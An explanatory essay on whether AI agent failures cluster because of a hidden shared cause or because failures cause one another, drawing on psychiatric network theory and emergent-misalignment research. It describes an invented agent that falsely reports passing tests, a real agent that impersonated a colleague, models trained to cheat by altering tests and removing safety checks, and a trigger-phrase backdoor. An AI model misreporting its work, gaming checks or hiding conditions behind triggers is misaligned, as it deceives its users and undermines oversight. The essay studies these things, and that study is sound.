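# Agent failure cascades: causal networks or hidden disorders?

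## Two explanations for failures that occur together

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. When an agent fails on a long task, several different things have often gone wrong. An unseen condition may have caused all of them, or the early failures may have helped cause the later ones. Psychologists and psychiatrists have debated the same two explanations since about 2008, because the symptoms of mental disorders also occur together. Their debate provides much of the vocabulary and mathematics for stating the two explanations precisely.

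In an invented example, a web service drops any request that takes longer than ten seconds, and a developer asks a coding agent to raise the limit to sixty, run the test suite and report back. The project folder holds settings.toml, which the service reads when it starts, and config.yaml, which is left over from an older version. At step 2 the agent lists the folder. At step 3 it writes that the service takes its settings from config.yaml, without having opened the start-up code, and changes the limit there. It then tries to make the service reload that file, but the service has no option for this and the command returns an error. Two variants of the command also fail. At step 7 the agent writes that the change is too small to need the test suite. At step 8 it tells the developer that the limit is now sixty seconds and that all tests pass, although the service still drops requests at ten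 seconds.

The run contains a false belief about a file, several invalid commands, a skipped check and a false report of success.

A hidden condition may cause all four failures. For example, training might have left the model with a tendency to settle for whatever looks finished. Such a model would guess which file matters, guess which options a command accepts, skip the tests and say that they passed. A task far beyond the model's ability might have the same effect, so the condition need not be in the model itself. On this account, the failures don't influence one another. If someone corrected the file name at step 3, the agent would probably still skip the tests and misreport the result.

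The failures may instead form a chain. The wrong file name led to commands that could not work. The errors left the agent with a problem it could not solve and a record full of failed attempts, which made it more likely to stop early. It skipped the tests, so it had no results to report and made an unsupported claim instead. A failure cascade is a series like this, in which earlier failures raise the chance of later ones. If someone corrected the file name at step 3, the agent would edit settings.toml, never try the impossible reload, and probably run the tests.

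Both explanations fit the record of the run. They differ on what would have happened if the model had picked the right file, and therefore on whether a developer should work on the model's general tendencies or on that particular choice.

### How one step reaches the next

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding program that assembles the text the model sees, passes its commands to the tools and keeps track of progress. A run is one attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of steps called a trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought, an action and an observation. At step 3 of the example, the thought is the sentence about config.yaml, the action is the edit, and the observation is whatever the computer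 returns, in this case a save with no errors reported. The example's eight steps are few compared with the runs Rahman and colleagues collected, which averaged 28 steps for repairing software and 33 for tasks in a computer terminal, with the longest reaching 200.

Later steps depend on earlier ones by two routes, the first of which is text. In the usual set-up, the model keeps no memory between steps. The harness sends it the record so far (the instructions, its earlier thoughts and commands, and the output of the tools), and the model writes the next step from that. When the record outgrows the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, the harness has to cut or summarise it. Until then, the sentence about config.yaml is part of the input to every later step. An agent's "belief", in this sense, is something that its text asserts and its later actions rely on.

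The other route is the environment, meaning the files, programs and services that the agent acts on. Deleting the mistaken sentence from the context would not undo the edit to config.yaml, which stays on the disk. An agent that later opened the file would find a sixty-second limit that looked correct.

A real run that Wang and colleagues examined shows both routes. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The belief that it had asked Alex persisted in the text, and the account still had the new name in the chat system after the run ended.

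A causal chain is possible and has a clear mechanism, but that does not show that chains explain most failures that occur together. Every step of a run also comes from the same model working on the same task, so a hidden condition affecting all the steps could explain the failures too.

### What counts as a failure type

A failure type is a recognisable kind of error or misconduct, such as an invalid command. Usage varies between studies. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome of the run. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions: the agent commits to something that changes the state of the task, the choice is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By that standard, a wrong guess that the evidence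 supported is not an error, even if it makes the run fail. The guess about config.yaml does count, because a list of file names gave the agent no good reason to choose one file over the other.

The types of failure in the invented run are common, but estimates of how common depend on which mistakes are counted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them and misread the code or the system in 11.56%. Malformed commands accounted for only 2.87%. Rahman and colleagues classified every labelled mistake in their runs, whether or not anyone complained. Faulty actions were the largest family, at 45.1%, and invalid commands and repeated actions were the most common types within it.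 The most likely reason for the gap is that a malformed command produces an error message, and the agent tries again before a developer has anything to object to.

Failure labels are partly a matter of choice. Tang and colleagues sort their episodes into seven main forms, while Rahman and colleagues drew up 88 categories and found examples of 78. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the same mistakes, the models agreed reasonably well on which of ten broad families a mistake belonged to (Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but poorly on the exact category (0.30). Some failures may therefore occur together because of how the types are defined, which takes neither a hidden condition nor a causal chain to explain. In the example, the claim that all tests pass is false partly because the agent never ran them. This counts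 as two failures that occur together if the codebook lists "skipped check" and "false report" separately, but as one if it treats an unfounded claim of success as a single type.

### Common causes and networks

Medicine has clear cases of hidden conditions. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) gives the example of a patient who coughs up blood, has chest pain and is short of breath. A physician may suspect a lung tumour, which would cause all three symptoms. If treatment destroys the tumour, all three fade. A latent cause is a shared cause of this kind that nobody has observed directly and that an observer infers from its several effects.

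If the tumour alone explains why the symptoms occur together, then the cough does not cause the chest pain, and suppressing the cough would not change the pain. Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues (2010), in *Comorbidity*, point out that the correlation between such symptoms is in that sense spurious. The equations of the factor model, the standard statistical form of the latent-cause view, include this assumption.

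A doctor can also find a tumour without asking about symptoms. *Mental disorders as complex networks* (Nuijten, Deserno and colleagues, 2016) notes that a brain scan may reveal a tumour in someone who has noticed nothing wrong, whereas no laboratory test can establish the presence of a common mental disorder independently of its symptoms. A hidden condition in an agent likewise needs evidence beyond the failures it is meant to explain. Calling a model careless because it made four careless mistakes, and then citing its carelessness to explain them, explains very little. The explanation becomes informative once someone can detect the condition separately or use it to predict new failures.

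Sleep problems show the other pattern. Nuijten and colleagues describe a woman they call Anna, whose chronic pain disturbs her sleep. She arrives at work too tired to concentrate, makes mistakes, feels guilty about them, and sleeps even less. Each problem helps to cause the next, and the last makes the first worse. No underlying disease causes her insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration in the way that a tumour causes a cough.

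A network represents such a pattern with a node for each symptom and a line or arrow, called an edge, for each direct influence between two symptoms. For the coding run, the nodes would be the four failure types. One arrow might run from the false belief to the invalid commands, and another from the skipped check to the false report. The network can contain loops, as Anna's does. For example, a skipped check leaves the false belief uncorrected, and the belief can then lead to more invalid commands. Cramer and colleagues call an influence "direct" if it is real, even if any number of unobserved processes lie along the way, such as the bodily regulation of sleep that connects a bad night with a tired morning.

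On this view, an influence is real if an intervention on the cause would change the probability of the effect. An intervention is a change that a person or outside event makes to one part of a system. Borsboom takes an edge from insomnia to fatigue to mean that if an intervention changed a person's sleep, the probability of fatigue would change. For the agent, an experimenter could stop the run at step 3, replace "config.yaml" with "settings.toml" in the agent's thought before it edits anything, and let it continue. One trial would prove little, since a model usually picks its words partly by chance and the same starting point can lead to different endings. The experimenter would restart the run from that point many times, with and without the correction, and compare how often the agent skips the tests. If the correction made no difference, the edge from the false belief towards the skipped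 check would have to be removed.

The test is important because plausible causal links are easy to propose. Network theorists often defend a link by saying that it makes sense, as it does for insomnia to cause fatigue. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* raises the objection that plausibility is not a reliable guide to causation. The chain in the coding run is also plausible, and would be equally plausible if it were wrong. Researchers can run the test on agents but not on psychiatric patients, because a clinician cannot go back to an earlier night and improve a patient's sleep.

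The two patterns can also coexist. If a tumour tires a patient directly and also makes her cough all night, her fatigue in the morning comes partly from a common cause and partly from a chain in which one symptom leads to another. Many agent runs may well be like this.

### How the dispute began

Psychiatric researchers had looked for a central mechanism behind each major disorder, as a tumour is behind the symptoms of cancer, but for most disorders they had not found one. The network idea was a response to that failure. *Psychometric perspectives on diagnostic systems* (Borsboom, 2008) set out four ways to understand how symptoms relate to disorders. Disorders might be convenient groupings, hidden categories, hidden dimensions, or networks of symptoms that cause one another. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* (Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) dates the conceptual foundations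 of the network approach to 2008 and its empirical foundations to 2010, when Cramer and colleagues published their paper.

Cramer and colleagues started from comorbidity, the presence of two or more disorders in one person. About 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also receive another diagnosis. The latent-cause view explains this as a correlation between two hidden disorders. Cramer and colleagues proposed instead that problems spread from symptom to symptom, often through symptoms that the two disorders share. They used data from a large American survey to draw a network of the symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety. Borsboom later went further and suggested that nobody had found the central mechanisms of mental disorders because there are none. He and Cramer also wrote, in a remark quoted by The Conversation, that depression cannot be treated as if it were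 a tumour.

Some of the objections to this view were good ones. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a psychiatrist who was broadly sympathetic to it raised the example of ketamine, a drug that can lift every symptom of depression almost at once. The symptoms come back after a week or so without treatment. If depression were only its symptoms, their return would be hard to explain, so something seems to have persisted while they were gone. Bipolar disorder is also hard for the network view to explain, because years of stable mood can separate episodes. Borsboom himself accepts that some disorders fit the theory better than others, and is unsure whether it can account for slowly developing conditions such as autism.

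Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including Borsboom, applied the theory to language models in 2025 in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*. They searched twelve models for internal features that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania, and reported that these features activate one another in cycles. Their nodes, such as guilt and risk-seeking, are very different from invalid commands, so the result bears only indirectly on a coding agent that edits the wrong file.

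Lee and colleagues also warn against reading their findings as evidence that language models are sentient, suffer or have mental disorders in a clinical sense. The same caution applies at least as strongly to failure types. When engineers speak of an agent's "symptoms", they mean visible signs of a fault. They would identify the false report of success in the invented run by comparing what the agent wrote with what it had done, so the label describes behaviour and does not imply illness or experience in the model.

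## The latent-cause view of agent failures

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a run. In the invented example, whatever disposed the agent to guess at step 3 was therefore still there at step 7. On the latent-cause view, a single condition could account for all four failures, whereas a causal chain needs a separate mechanism for each link. Measuring that condition might help predict kinds of failure the agent has not yet shown, and removing it would make every kind of failure it causes rarer at once.

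Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state the view in almost exactly these terms in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They argue that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's "character", a latent variable that governs how the model responds across tasks. They do not claim that it is the only such variable. A defender of the view can also allow that some failures cause others, as long as the shared condition is the main cause of the failures, although the standard statistical model is stricter.

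### A factor model for yes-or-no failures

Let x_i stand for failure type i, with the value 1 if it occurs in a run and 0 if it does not. Let θ (theta) stand for the hidden condition, with higher values meaning a worse one. The factor model gives the probability of each failure as

P(x_i = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i θ + b_i)))

The parameter b_i sets how common the failure is when θ is zero, which is about 5% of the time for b_i = −3 and 50% for b_i = 0. The loading, a_i, sets how steeply the probability rises with θ. Designers of school tests use the same formula, with θ as a pupil's ability and x_i as a correct answer to question i.

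The central assumption is that the failures are independent at any given value of θ. The probability of seeing several of them together is then the product of their separate probabilities:

P(x_1, …, x_k | θ) = P(x_1 | θ) × … × P(x_k | θ)

Suppose half of an agent's runs are careless (θ = 1) and half are careful (θ = −1), and that the false belief has a = 2 and b = −1 while the skipped check has a = 1 and b = −1. By the formula, the false belief then occurs in 73% of careless runs and 5% of careful ones, and the skipped check occurs in 50% of careless runs and 12% of careful ones. Within each type of run, the agent is equally likely to skip the check whether or not it holds the false belief. But an observer who cannot see θ and pools all the runs will find a skipped check in 48% of the runs with the false belief and 20% of the others, so the belief will look like a cause of the skipped check,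 though in this model the belief has no effect on the check.

The same reasoning covers any pair of failures. With p_i(θ) as shorthand for the first formula, independence at each θ implies

Cov(x_i, x_j) = Cov(p_i(θ), p_j(θ))

so two failures vary together only because both of their probabilities follow θ. If both loadings are positive, both probabilities rise with θ and the covariance has to be positive. A single θ with positive loadings throughout therefore makes every failure type correlate positively with every other, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. A failure with a negative loading would become rarer as the rest became more common.

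On the latent-cause view, an intervention that moves θ by an amount d changes the log-odds of failure i by a_i × d, so all the failures with positive loadings become more or less likely together. Preventing one failure doesn't change θ, so the others stay as likely as before.

The formula does not specify what θ represents. It could be a lasting property of a model, the difficulty of a task, or a state the agent enters during one run. The choice matters because a property that is fixed between runs cannot explain why a model's failures cluster in some attempts at a task but not in others.

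### The p factor and a general factor for alignment

Psychiatry also has a positive manifold, since almost every pair of common disorders is linked by comorbidity. *The p Factor* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2014) analysed the symptoms of about a thousand people from Dunedin, New Zealand, assessed repeatedly between the ages of 18 and 38. One general dimension summarised their liability to all the common disorders. Caspi and colleagues named it p, after g, the general factor derived from the correlations between mental tests.

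People with high p scores had more difficulty in daily life, more mental illness in their families and more signs of poor brain function in early childhood. The case for a latent cause needs evidence beyond the symptoms themselves, and these associations provide some, but they don't show that p is a single thing. It could be an average over many distinct problems, and mathematicians have proved that a network of symptoms that promote one another can produce the same correlations.

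In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models. They wrote or generated 904 scenarios that put a model under pressure. In one, a user asks for help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and answers each objection by citing past successes. A judge model scored each response from 1 (shows exactly the problem the scenario tests for) to 5 (exemplary). They averaged these scores to give each of 24 models a score on 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy protection, power-seeking and safe use of tools.

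Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, with a mean of 0.54. Petrova and Burden then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. A principal component summarises the data without assuming, as the factor model does, that a hidden variable produced the scores. But a single θ would be expected to produce a strong first component. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, and suggest that training on one behaviour may improve others and that a model's general score may predict how it handles untested situations.

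Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours loaded positively, from 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) to 0.963 for strategic deception. The exception was self-preservation, at −0.113. It is safest to read this as no relationship, because with 24 models a correlation has to reach about 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the strongest negative correlation involving self-preservation was −0.26. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring rules imply the opposite. A model scores 5 on self-preservation by supporting human control, for instance by saying that its kill switch should stay in place, so a negative loading would mean that models with good scores elsewhere did slightly worse on self-preservation.

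The main statistical weakness is that the sample has fewer models than behaviours. Petrova and Burden therefore could not run the usual tests of whether a dataset can support a factor analysis, and they accept that the structure may not be stable. They argue that several indicators agree. For example, only the first component was larger than random data would produce, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the behaviours measure one thing, was 0.978. But some of that agreement is automatic, because 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.54 must give an alpha of about 0.98.

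The factor may also simply measure capability. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the general factor correlated with capability at 0.72. Petrova and Burden answer that this accounts for only about 52% of the variance. Part of the remainder could reflect the companies that built the models. A company that invests heavily in safety training will tend to improve honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together, and Petrova and Burden concede that similar training across objectives could produce the pattern. The common cause would then be the company's training programme, which would not require a single mechanism inside the model.

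The general factor could also come from the judge. One model scored all 37 behaviours, and if a general impression swayed its scores, that alone would create a general factor. Human raters' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84, but the raters rarely agreed with it on which specific faults a response contained (an F1 score of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Emergent misalignment

Comparing finished models cannot show what would happen if someone changed θ. A 2025 discovery made something close to that experiment possible. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and advocating wiping out humanity. Broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called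 emergent misalignment. Experts had failed to predict it in a preregistered survey.

After training, other kinds of misconduct became more common along with insecure code. In the factor model, this would happen if training had changed θ. Raising b_i for insecure code alone would have made only that failure more common.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how strongly different kinds of misconduct vary together. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) on each of thirteen datasets. They scored eight behaviours before and after fine-tuning, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, using only questions outside the subject of the training data. After they subtracted each dataset's average effect, a single component explained 77.5% of the variance in the 104 results, with positive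 loadings on all eight behaviours. Control models trained on good answers, nearly always to the same questions, barely changed.

This is a better test than comparing finished models, because Domingues and colleagues caused the change themselves. However, subtracting the dataset averages leaves mostly differences between the eight models, and these were large. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of the Qwen model's unusual architecture. If so, the shared component may partly measure how well the training worked on each model, since a model on which it worked well would change more on every behaviour.

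These experiments do rule out cascades, which makes them especially useful to the latent-cause view. Each test question goes to the model in a separate conversation, so no text or altered file can carry a failure from one answer to the next. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation and a bigoted answer in another, something lasting in the model has to connect the two. But because the experiments exclude cascades, they are weak evidence of how much of the clustering within a long run comes from one failure causing another.

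### Steering a persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a lasting underlying cause. They first showed that insecure code was not the only training data that could make a model broadly misaligned. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or personal finance had the same effect, and so did reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, in this case one with 2.1 million features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space.

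The search had four stages. The OpenAI group ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They took the top 1,000 and steered with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. They adjusted α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the largest effect on misconduct. They then read the texts on which each feature was most active to work out what it represented.

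The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the group named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misconduct. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main fine-tuning experiments from every aligned one. When the group mixed good and bad training data, the feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, although the model still scored zero for misconduct. Misconduct appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. This is the closest result in the AI literature to detecting a hidden disorder before its symptoms appear.

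Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model learned in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns from a vast amount of text, including the words of villains and cynics, and becomes able to imitate such characters. During fine-tuning, strengthening one of these personas is an effective way to make bad answers more likely, but it also brings out the persona's other habits.

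One of their side experiments is closer to the work of a coding agent. They trained models to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by modifying the tests. These models scored zero on the main test of misconduct, but they more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. They also more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have, which resembles the false report in the invented run. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat than in a model trained without cheating. Strengthening this feature in ordinary GPT-4o made the model remove safety checks more often, but did not increase confident answers without tools. Strengthening a separate feature, active on conversations in which someone lies, did increase them. So the misconduct most like the agent's false report responded to a different feature from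 the one that controlled the most dramatic cases.

### Where the hidden cause comes from

Two follow-ups from 2026 examined the persona explanation further. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering experiments on four open-weight models from three families. About 20% of the 126 features they had picked out as promising caused misconduct when strengthened. The largest effect came from a feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B that is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

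To check that steering doesn't simply break models, Vetter and colleagues also tried 50 features per model, picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. In the three models for which they report averages, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. Steering also reduced misconduct in a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, where strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

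To find out what kind of text the features come from, they searched a million web pages for those that activated each feature most. These pages included villains from fiction, accounts of domination and control, and a lot of sarcasm. But fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, even after a model had tidied them into questions and answers. The highest misconduct rate was 4.6%, from a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same pages raised misconduct to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar pairs based on random pages reached 4% under the same settings.

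Harmful content is therefore not enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the persona may already exist after pre-training. Fine-tuning would then attach it to the assistant's role, and examples in an assistant's style would do this efficiently. Their search does not prove where the personas come from, because the models' real training data is secret and the million pages they searched were a stand-in for it.

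The other follow-up concerns why training moves the shared condition at all, when the data rewards only one narrow behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject and stay well behaved elsewhere, but only if training includes an extra penalty, a KL divergence loss, on changes to the model's output probabilities. They found that the general solution fits the training data better than this narrow one, survives small disturbances to the model better, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pre-training text. In the factor model's terms, training moves θ more easily than a single b_i. If that holds for agents, a developer who accidentally rewards one bad habit, such as claiming success without checking, should expect the agent to develop others too.

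### One hidden cause or several

The main objection is that there may be no single θ. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models misaligned by different datasets end up with nearly the same internal direction for misconduct. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity depends on which datasets are compared. They measured it by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, an open model, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

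They then tested whether removing one model's misalignment direction would also treat the other model. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is hard to explain if both models share a single condition. However, the test covers only one base model and one pair of datasets, and the starting rate was low.

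Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, misconduct was greatest on questions that the original model represented as close to the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. Models merely instructed to be evil showed no such trend on average, but the correlations for the four models tested ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average is a poor guide to how an instructed persona behaves in any one of them. The dependence on distance is the stronger finding, and it suggests that θ varies with the question even when the weights stay the same. In an agent, θ could then vary from step to step as the text in the model's context changes.

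The evidence for persona features supports a similar objection. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, it recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. A feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training data also led to different mixtures of misconduct, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. Domingues and colleagues also found that among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a standard misalignment test, 68% differed substantially on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception.

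The factor model can account for more than one hidden condition by adding dimensions. With two conditions, the term a_i θ becomes a_i1 θ_1 + a_i2 θ_2, and each failure has a loading on both. A persona that produces a dozen kinds of misconduct is still a latent cause, even if another persona produces a different dozen. But every added dimension makes the view easier to fit to any data and weakens its strongest prediction, that all failures rise and fall together. Researchers have also steered models with internal representations of emotions, which adds more candidate conditions.

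Some of the evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misconduct in a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1%, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. A shared condition would explain why so little training on one subject repairs behaviour on others. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery that came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The experiments also gave only limited support for stable internal signs of the condition. It is unclear whether answer length affected Wang and colleagues' result, but rapid recovery is weaker evidence of a shared condition than steering is.

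In their own experiments, Su and colleagues trained two models on answers written in an evil character and found much more misconduct than after training on incorrect advice, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But malice that spreads to other subjects is less surprising here than after training on insecure code, because openly malicious answers give a model direct practice at being malicious. More usefully, they showed that the condition can lie dormant. They trained a model on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to prompts without one. The model then behaved almost normally until the phrase appeared, so a developer who looked only at its ordinary behaviour would have missed the condition.

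### A diagnostic manual for machines

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) classifies AI failures the way a psychiatric manual classifies disorders. It names 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, which range from failures of knowledge to failures in using tools. Each entry has diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, possible remedies and a comparable human disorder, which Watson and Hessami intend only as an analogy.

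Most of the entries do not yet support a latent-cause reading, in which an engineer observes the signs, infers the disorder and treats it, although the format suggests one. "Synthetic confabulation", for example, means confidently producing plausible falsehoods. The label would cover the agent's claim in the invented run that all tests pass, but it would add nothing to the observation that the agent made the claim without running them. The listed causes are presumed, and the classification includes no measurements of whether the signs of one dysfunction occur together more often than signs picked from several.

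Some of the categories are not latent causes even in principle. "Recursive curse syndrome" is a clinical name for a cascade in which the model's output gets steadily worse as it builds on its own earlier errors. A manual that includes this category has no single theory of why failures occur together.

An entry could become more than a description if researchers found an internal state that is present before the signs appear, and showed that manipulating this state changes the signs. "Malignant persona inversion", in which a helpful model becomes a hostile opposite of itself, is the best candidate, because the toxic persona feature roughly fits it and meets both conditions in GPT-4o. Developers can also block features of this kind during training. There is no comparable evidence for a tendency to settle for whatever looks finished, which might have caused all four failures in the invented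 run.

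## The network view of agent failures

In the network view, each failure raises the chance of others, so failures will cluster even without a hidden condition and may continue after their original cause is gone. In the factor model, failures never affect one another and cluster only because of the hidden condition.

Borsboom developed this idea into a general theory of mental disorders. He proposes that a disorder consists of the problems diagnostic manuals already list as symptoms, and that these symptoms directly cause one another. Strongly linked symptoms tend to appear together, and clinicians who keep seeing the same group give it a name, such as depression. The theory also holds that symptoms in a strongly connected network can keep one another active long after the event that triggered them.

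The principle that equates the components with listed symptoms is the easiest to doubt, and Borsboom accepts that it is strict. For agents, this means the nodes are whatever failure types a codebook contains, so two labels for one mistake would look like two nodes joined by a strong edge.

Borsboom uses the term "external field" for everything that acts on the symptoms from outside the network. Examples include bereavement and even inflammation inside the body, which counts as external because no symptom in the network corresponds to it. For an agent, the external field would include a hard task, a misleading file name or a tool that stops working. It could also include a general tendency to carelessness in the model's weights. An outside factor may affect several symptoms at once, so the network theory allows for shared causes. Unlike the latent-cause view, it also holds that failures have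 effects of their own once they have begun.

According to Borsboom, a disorder develops in four phases. At first the person has no symptoms, and the links between them exist only as dispositions. For example, a bad night would exhaust her, but she is sleeping well. Then an outside event activates one or two symptoms, which in turn activate their neighbours. The fourth phase depends on how strong the links are. If they are weak, the symptoms fade as the event recedes. Borsboom understands normal grief this way, although a grieving person can have exactly the symptoms of depression for a while. If the links are strong, the symptoms sustain one another, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, which outlasts the trauma.

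Someone can therefore have no symptoms and still be vulnerable, if the links between symptoms are strong but nothing has triggered any of them. An agent that has had no failures on easy tasks might be vulnerable in the same way.

An agent's failures can outlast their trigger too. Suppose the server an agent downloads software packages from goes down for two minutes. The agent concludes that it has no network access, writes its own substitute for a missing package and changes the project to use it. The substitute causes new errors, which the agent blames on the lack of network access, so it writes more substitutes. The server is back up by then, but the agent never tries it again.

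The new errors matter in this example because persistence alone would be weak evidence of a causal network. A person's insomnia has to recur every night to remain a problem, but an agent's mistaken sentence or altered file may outlast its trigger simply because nobody erased it. In a causal network, the failures must also renew one another, as the substitutes and the false belief do here.

### A network of four failures

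The four failure types from the invented coding run are enough to show how this works. Let x_i be 1 if failure i is active and 0 if it is not. "Active" now has to describe something that can stop as well as start. For example, the agent currently holds a false belief, or is currently leaving its work unchecked. The probability that a failure is active depends on the others:

P(x_i = 1 | others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w × n)))

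Here n is the number of other active failures, b sets how likely a failure is when no others are active, and w is the edge strength, which for simplicity is the same for every pair. The curve is the same as in the factor model, but n replaces the hidden condition θ. *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) models depression with a fuller version, in which each symptom has its own threshold and each pair of symptoms has its own weight.

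With b = −3, a failure has a 4.7% chance of being active when no other failure is active, whatever the value of w. At w = 0.5, one other active failure raises that chance to 7.6%, two raise it to 12% and three to 18%. At w = 2, one other active failure raises it to 27%, two to 73% and three to 95%.

Now suppose that the process goes on for a long time, and that at each moment one randomly chosen failure switches on or off with the probability given by the rule. The share of time that the network spends in any particular combination of k active failures is then proportional to

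exp(b × k + w × k(k − 1)/2)

because k active failures form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes w. None or all of the failures can be active in only one way, one or three of them in four ways, and two of them in six. At w = 2, multiplying by these counts gives 1, 0.20, 0.11, 0.20 and 1 for zero to four active failures. Dividing each by their sum, 2.51, gives the last column below.

| Active failures | No edges (w = 0) | Weak edges (w = 0.5) | Strong edges (w = 2) |
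|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 16.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 39.9% |

With weak edges, the network has no failures about 82% of the time, much as it would with no edges, and all four failures are active only about 0.01% of the time. With strong edges, it has no failures about 40% of the time and all four about 40% of the time. These two states have the same b and w and differ only in which failures are active. But someone who observed the network at random moments would seem to see two kinds of agent, one healthy and one disordered, and might well conclude that a hidden condition separated them.

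Starting from one active failure, the weakly connected network reaches full failure before returning to a clean state in about 0.2% of attempts, compared with 23% for the strongly connected network. Once all four failures are active in the strongly connected network, each has only a 4.7% chance of clearing when its turn comes, the same as the chance of a failure appearing in a clean run.

The network model and the factor model also predict different results if a developer makes one of the four failures impossible. Under the factor model, the other three would stay as common as before. In the strongly connected network, each of the other three would drop from being active 50% of the time to 11%. In the weakly connected network, each would drop only from 5.2% to 5.0%, so an experimenter could easily miss the effect and conclude that the edges did not exist.

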